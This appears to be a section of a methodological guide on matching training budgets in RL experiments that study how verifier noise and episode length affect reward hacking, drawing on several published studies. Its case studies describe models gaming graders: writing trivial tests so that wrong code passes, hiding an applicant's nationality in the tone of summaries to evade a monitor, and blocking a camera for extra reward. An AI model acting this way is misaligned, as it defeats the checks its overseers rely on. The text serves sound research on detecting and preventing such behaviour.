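If the learning rate decays during training, a checkpoint saved partway through a run differs from the final model of a shorter run. Suppose the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over each planned run in the example. After 50 updates, the long level on the few-updates schedule has finished its decay, while the short level's rate is still at 75% of its peak, and the sum of its learning rates so far is 1.75 times the long level's. The short-level model has taken bigger steps and has not had the period of small steps in which noise averages out, so episode length may not be the cause of a difference between the two models at update 50.

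Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant after a 10-update warm-up, which lets them read results for many budgets from one run. If the recipe needs a decay, the experimenter can add a short one at each budget she wants to compare. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this in pretraining. It takes 14 checkpoints from one main run, at between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and finishes each with 5 billion tokens at a falling learning rate. In the example, she could save the short run at updates 50, 100 and 200, train each copy for 10 more updates while the learning rate falls to zero, and do the same at the long level.

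Experimenters also have to decide how to handle warm-up, because ten updates are 5% of a 200-update run but 20% of a 50-update run. Li, Wang and colleagues began their PPO runs with 30 updates that trained only the network that predicts future reward. These updates used 7,680 responses at the smallest batch size and 122,880 at the largest, so the researchers reset the sample count to zero when they began training the model itself. Including the warm-up would have made the large batches look much less efficient.

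### Repeated passes over the prompts

Suppose each update in the example draws 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, from a set of 3,200 prompts. Over 200 updates, the short level and the long level under the equal-episode schedule each go through the set four times. The other two long schedules go through it once. A difference in behaviour could come from seeing the same problems repeatedly. Cutting the long level's set to 800 prompts would equalize the number of passes but would also reduce variety.

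A few passes over the same problems probably matter little for ordinary performance. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fixed the total amount of training data and varied how often the model saw each mathematics problem. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to accuracy on new problems, but 100 led to clear overfitting. The threshold depends on the rest of the training setup. Cheng and colleagues found that with 6,000 problems, validation scores kept improving as rollouts per problem increased to 512. With 500 problems, scores improved only up to 256 rollouts, and 512 led to overfitting and lower scores.

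Both studies measured correct answers to mathematics problems. Repetition might matter sooner for reward hacking, since some loopholes are specific to particular tasks and each repeat gives the model another chance to find them. Long tasks also take more work to write, so the long level often has fewer prompts and repeats them more when both levels run the same number of episodes. Using equally many tasks at both levels is safer, even if it means discarding short ones.

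### Prompts and rollouts per prompt

The experimenter can reach the small-batch schedule's 128 episodes by keeping 8 rollouts per prompt and cutting to 16 prompts, or by keeping all 64 prompts and cutting to 2 rollouts each. The choice matters under GRPO because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal. If the model solves 19% of the long tasks, 81% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, but only 31% of groups of two do. An average update would then use about 104 rollouts with groups of eight and 39 with groups of two, so it is better to keep the group size and cut the number of prompts.

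Cheng and colleagues studied this division systematically, with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They write the sampling budget as

C = prompts per batch × rollouts per prompt × updates

and look for the best split at each C. With small budgets, few rollouts per prompt and many updates worked best. The best number of rollouts rose with the budget and then levelled off, at a lower value for hard problems than for easy ones. On easy problems, the choice of rollouts per prompt moved the validation score by 9.2% and the number of prompts per batch by only 1.9%. On hard problems the two mattered about equally, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

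Khatri and colleagues, in contrast, found that the split made almost no difference. However, they tested only 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt at a fixed, moderate batch size, and suggest that clearer differences may appear with larger batches. Cheng and colleagues tested 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt. Within the range that most experiments on behaviour have the compute to run, the split is probably secondary as long as it is the same at every level.

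Even so, no single split is likely to be best for both episode lengths, since longer tasks are usually harder. Extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it solve problems it had rarely or never solved before. If more rollouts help a model find rare solutions, they may also help it find rare hacks, so group size is a poor setting to tune separately for each episode length when hacking is the outcome.

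Changing the unit of the budget can also reverse which setting looks better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt on grade-school mathematics. The model learned faster with 64 rollouts when progress was measured against the number of training problems, but 5 rollouts did better for much of training when it was measured against operations, and the final scores were similar.

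Cheng and colleagues measure their budget in rollouts because nobody can know in advance how many tokens a run will generate. They found that measuring it in tokens gives nearly the same curve for the best number of rollouts, and they explain that the average response length, which converts rollouts into tokens, is nearly constant. An experiment on episode length varies that average, which is four times as high at the long level as at the short one. If both levels get the same number of tokens, the long level gets a quarter as many rollouts, so its optimal split has to be looked up at a smaller rollout budget.

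## Checking the match and reporting the result

Filters, judges and changes in response length can alter the compute and samples each level receives during training from what the schedule assigned, so the experimenter needs to log every run. She also needs to examine the result under more than one budget before attributing it to verifiability or episode length.

### What to log

The table below is an invented log of two runs with identical settings apart from the grader. The clean run uses an exact grader, and the noisy run uses a model judge. Both train an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts of equal difficulty. After 200 updates of 512 episodes each, the model solves 80% of the prompts in the clean run and 60% in the noisy run.

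| Measurement | Clean | Noisy | What the difference indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, start → now | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.35 | The model is learning to trigger errors |
| False-negative rate, start → now | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.10 | J has fallen from 0.70 to 0.55 |
| Reward variance | 0.16 | 0.22 | Errors add spread |
| Groups with unequal rewards | 83% | 95% | More groups affect the update |
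| Gradient norm (clean = 1) | 1.00 | 1.07 | Follows the row above, not learning |
| KL distance, one update | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | Mostly random movement |
| KL distance, 50 updates | 0.075 | 0.056 | Less steady movement |
| KL distance, 200 updates | 0.60 | 0.30 | Less steady movement |
| Episodes | 102,400 | 102,400 | Matched |
| Tokens | 205 million | 266 million | Responses have grown longer |
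| Operations, without the judge | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | Compute is not matched |
| Truncated responses | 2% | 9% | More rewards depend on length |

The verifier's error rates have to come from the current model's own responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

The noisy run has higher reward variance and a larger share of usable groups, but by the variance formula given earlier, only a third of its variance comes from real differences between responses. The higher figures therefore don't show that it has a richer learning signal.

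KL distance, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed, is more informative over many updates than over one. For small changes, it grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. The random drift described earlier adds to that square in proportion to the number of updates, while steady movement in one direction adds in proportion to the number of updates squared. Between 50 and 200 updates, random drift alone would multiply the KL distance by 4. The clean run ends 0.30 above four times its value at 50 updates, and the noisy run ends about 0.075 above four times its own. Because the noisy run's excess is a quarter of the clean run's, it implies about half as much steady movement per update. This method is rough because the direction of learning shifts during a run, and a model that is learning to fool its judge also moves steadily.

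An experimenter who finds a mismatch in the log can change the schedule or add an arm. She should not drop the runs that drifted, because that would be selecting on a post-treatment variable.

### Reading one result under two budgets

Suppose a researcher trains a model with clean or noisy rewards, on episodes of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The noisy rewards contain only random errors. Each update uses 512 episodes. The learning rate is constant, so she can evaluate each run at any point in training. The figures below are invented and show the share of test attempts in which the model hacks the reward.

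| Updates | Clean, short | Noisy, short | Clean, long | Noisy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 52% | 16% |
| 100 | 24% | 8% | 64% | 52% |
| 200 | 44% | 24% | 68% | 64% |
| 400 | not run | 44% | not run | 68% |

To match updates, she compares all four conditions at 200 updates. To match tokens, she compares the short conditions at 200 updates with the long ones at 50. The effects of noise and length below are each averaged over both levels of the other factor. The interaction is the effect of noise on long episodes minus its effect on short ones.

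| Effect on hacking, in points | Equal updates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rewards | −12 | −28 |
| Long episodes | +32 | 0 |
| Interaction | +16 | −16 |

Noisy rewards reduce hacking under both budgets. She can conclude that a developer who stops at either budget will see less hacking with these rewards, but not that noise makes a model less inclined to hack. The noisy runs might simply be slower, and neither budget tests for this because both give the clean and noisy runs at each episode length the same number of updates. Repeating a comparison under a second budget tests the effect only against explanations on which the two budgets differ. In this example the noisy runs are slower, and each needs twice as many updates to match the clean run, reaching after 400 updates the level the clean run reached after 200.

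She can conclude that long episodes produce more hacking per update, and that on average they make no difference for a fixed number of tokens. She can't conclude that length has no effect at equal tokens, because long episodes raise hacking by 8 points with clean rewards and lower it by 8 with noisy ones, and the two effects cancel in the average. She also can't say that the extra tokens caused the 32-point difference, since the long runs also had four times as many updates and rewards at 200 updates as at 50.

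Noise halves the speed of learning at both lengths, but the interaction changes sign because the long runs are at different points on their learning curves under the two budgets. At 50 updates hacking is rising steeply, so a slower run is far behind, but by 200 it has almost levelled off and being slower hardly matters. Using only equal updates, she might have reported that noise matters less in long tasks, or, using only equal tokens, that it matters more. Converting the rates to log-odds does not remove the reversal. She can conclude only that the interaction depends on the budget, and she should report both values.

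Interactions also need more seeds. If hacking rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points and each condition has five seeds, the standard error is 2.7 points for the noise and length effects and 5.4 points for the interaction. An equally precise estimate of the interaction would require 20 seeds per condition.

Averages can also mislead when a run either finds a loophole or misses it. If half of all runs at some level would find it, three seeds will all give the same outcome a quarter of the time, hiding the variation. The experimenter should plot every seed and use more than three where possible.

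### A leaky test suite with identical settings

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two verifiers on short Python problems. The "leaky" arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem, which consistently accept some wrong programs. The "hardened" arm instead used about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 problems, with five seeds and 400 updates per arm, and tested both arms on 292 other problems using the additional tests.

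Zhang registered before training that the leak would count as harmless on average if the data ruled out a lead of 1.5 points or more for the hardened arm. The hardened arm led by 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, so the result met this criterion.

Identical settings gave both arms the same problems, number of rollouts, number of updates and optimizer settings. Several entries in the log still differed:

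- The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward.
- In 11.9% of the leaky arm's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the additional tests. All the positive advantage in those groups went to such programs.
- Both arms had a limit of 640 tokens per response, but responses below the limit could still differ in length. The hardened arm also ran about 34 times as many tests per program. "Identical compute", as Zhang describes it, is therefore only approximately true.

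The arms also differed less in verifiability than one might expect from the word "leaky". About 15% of the programs that the leaky arm rewarded failed the additional tests. Since about half of all the leaky arm's programs passed both sets of tests, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong programs that were rewarded) was roughly 18%, which gives a J of about 0.8. But when Zhang audited the rewarded failures, only 48% contained wrong code. Most of the others failed because the additional tests had defects or disputable requirements, and allowing for this puts J nearer 0.9. Even random errors at that rate would slow learning only slightly, so the small gap is weak evidence about whether persistent errors are more harmful than random ones.

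The 1.5-point margin was also generous. Training improved scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out problems from the same collection and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second collection, so a loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled more than half of the gain. The upper bound of 0.75 points is more reassuring, but it still allows a loss of about a quarter to a half of the gain.

Zhang cautions that five seeds would often fail to reveal true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. In an exact test that randomly flips the sign of each seed's difference, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32 with five pairs of runs and 1/8 with three, so three seeds could never reach the usual 5% threshold.

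The leak might have done more damage later, so Zhang trained two other small models in new runs of 800 updates, with three seeds per arm and learning-rate schedules that covered the full run. The share of groups that rewarded only false positives did not grow. For one model, the experiment could have detected growth of 0.43 percentage points per 100 updates. For the other, it could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points over the whole run.

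By the checklist, this is a well-documented same-recipe comparison with matched episodes and updates. It supports the conclusion that replacing these tests made little difference, on average, to these small models' abilities over 400 updates. It is less informative about reward hacking, because the models showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests. The untrained models already made the same mistakes as the trained ones.

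### A shorter horizon with unreported budgets

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied whether a shorter horizon for credit assignment prevents hacks that need several steps. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a coding problem in its first turn and a solution in its second, and the solution's reward depended on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first turn credit for the second turn's reward, and the model learned to write trivial tests that a wrong solution could pass. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trained each turn only on its own reward. The first turn's reward was a judge's rating of whether the tests were valid and correct. MONA models earned less training reward but wrote solutions that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

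This design separates episode length from the horizon, which plain GRPO ties together. Every episode had two turns under both methods, and only the horizon changed. Farquhar and colleagues also kept the base model, the problems and the sources of reward the same. They used ten seeds for the coding task and five for a second task about loan applications, with hyperparameters "chosen so that both methods work".

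They do not report matched totals of updates, tokens or compute for the two methods, and they withhold some details of the training procedure as proprietary. At least two other quantities may have differed:

- **Batch size.** MONA splits each two-turn episode into two one-turn episodes before the update. The stated batch size is 16, but if it counts episodes after the split, each MONA update covered half as many complete attempts.
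- **Reward variance in the first turn.** The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the solution. Under ordinary training, the larger reward also counted towards the first turn, but under MONA only the small one did.

Results from the loan task make it unlikely that MONA models avoided hacking because they had learned less. In that task, models had to predict decisions that matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.4. MONA models came close to it, so they had learned nearly everything available without the hack. Models given ordinary training exceeded 0.4 by hiding nationality in the tone of their summaries.

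The most direct evidence comes from a grid game in which an agent could block a camera and collect extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always used this hack, and the agent learned to stop. An agent that had learned too little would have kept hacking. They plot the best of three runs but describe all three as similar. The test used an ideal approval signal in a small game, so it supports the explanation for the language-model results but does not prove it.

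Another version of the game computes the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backwards from later rewards. A horizon of M steps takes exactly M updates, so giving the short horizon as many updates as the long one would turn it into a long horizon. Equal updates would therefore be a meaningless control here.

The coding results also show why one checkpoint is not enough. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the code, and the only early sign of trouble was that ordinary training produced narrower tests. By about 500 steps, ordinary training had led to heavy reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give good evidence that the horizon changed which behaviour the reward favoured, but the size of the difference at any given step is hard to interpret without the budgets.

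### Random rewards as a baseline

The random-error arm described earlier keeps some of the learning signal. A random-reward arm removes all of it by deciding every reward with a coin toss, which makes J zero. Any change in behaviour then cannot come from information about which responses were good, so this arm is a useful check on how much training changes a model in other ways.

Those changes can be large. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. An experimenter who had run only a noisy verifier might have credited it with most of such a gain. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

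Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. If clipping limits the relative increase in a token's probability to 20%, a token at 2% stops being reinforced at 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Random rewards could therefore strengthen behaviour that the model already favours, some of which happens to help with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or harmed it, and proposes that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for the Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping because it considers the bias from clipping too small to explain the effect.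 It argues that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations is complete. They trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, from before and shortly after it began training on higher-quality data, on exactly the same stored responses and random rewards. With responses from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The difference between the checkpoints' gains must therefore come from the models themselves. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so memorized answers cannot explain all of the gain.

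In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

The size of the original effect is also in doubt, because the untrained model's score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized the baseline evaluations in this and similar papers. Graphcore Research's short review, *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed starting score as 49.4% and the re-evaluated score as 64.3%. If the trained scores stayed the same, the gain from random rewards would fall to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as the original paper, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. Some of the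 apparent learning may therefore have been a change in how the model responded to its prompt.

A random-reward arm in a hacking experiment should use the same prompts, clipping and number of updates as the other arms. The probability of giving a reward also matters, because it sets the share of groups with unequal rewards. The arm also needs many seeds, because a single run could be far from the average. In one of Mao and colleagues' conditions, the average gain was 4.5 points while the best run gained 66.5.

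The experimenter should also report the untrained model's result, and should not subtract the random-reward result from the others, because a model trained on an informative reward may never go through the changes that random rewards cause.

### Equal budgets at evaluation

Even when training is matched, a comparison can be unfair if the models are evaluated differently. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using the same prompts, the same sampling settings and 32 answers per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one model's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while another's rose by 1.6 points. Some of the original reports used different metrics, so these changes are not due to the number of samples alone. Tu and colleagues also note that the random seed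 and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.

The same problem arises with hacking rates. If a model hacks in 10% of attempts, and attempts are independent, it will hack at least once in eight attempts on 57% of problems. A study that allows one attempt per problem at one level and eight at the other could therefore measure a large difference between identical models. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting results against the number of attempts and using at least three seeds.

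When episode length varies, testing every model under both the short and the long limit shows whether training or the test conditions caused a difference. A hack that takes 12 turns, for example, cannot appear in a test with a limit of 10. Unfinished attempts also have to be counted the same way for every model. If 30 of 100 attempts hack and 40 are cut off before doing so, the hacking rate is 30% of all attempts but 50% of finished ones, so the paper should report both.

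### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol because many of the 58 studies describe the verifier too briefly for others to reproduce its errors. The main items are as follows.

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version and settings, with the evaluation grader described separately |
| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; the pattern of errors; attempts to fool any model judge |
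| Training | Exact-grader reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success in one attempt and in several; seeds or variance |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; a contamination check and tests newer than the model |
| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy of the rewards, not only of the labels behind them |
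| Data and release | Audited answer keys; the verifier's verdicts; code |

The item on model families matters because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use Qwen. The random-reward results suggest that Qwen models respond unusually to weak rewards. If they do, much of the evidence on noisy verifiers may reflect how Qwen in particular responds.

An experiment on verifiability or episode length also has to report updates, episodes, tokens and compute, which the protocol does not cover. For each level, the paper should give the planned and actual totals, including discarded rollouts and grading, along with the learning-rate schedule, the tuning rule and how truncated responses were handled.
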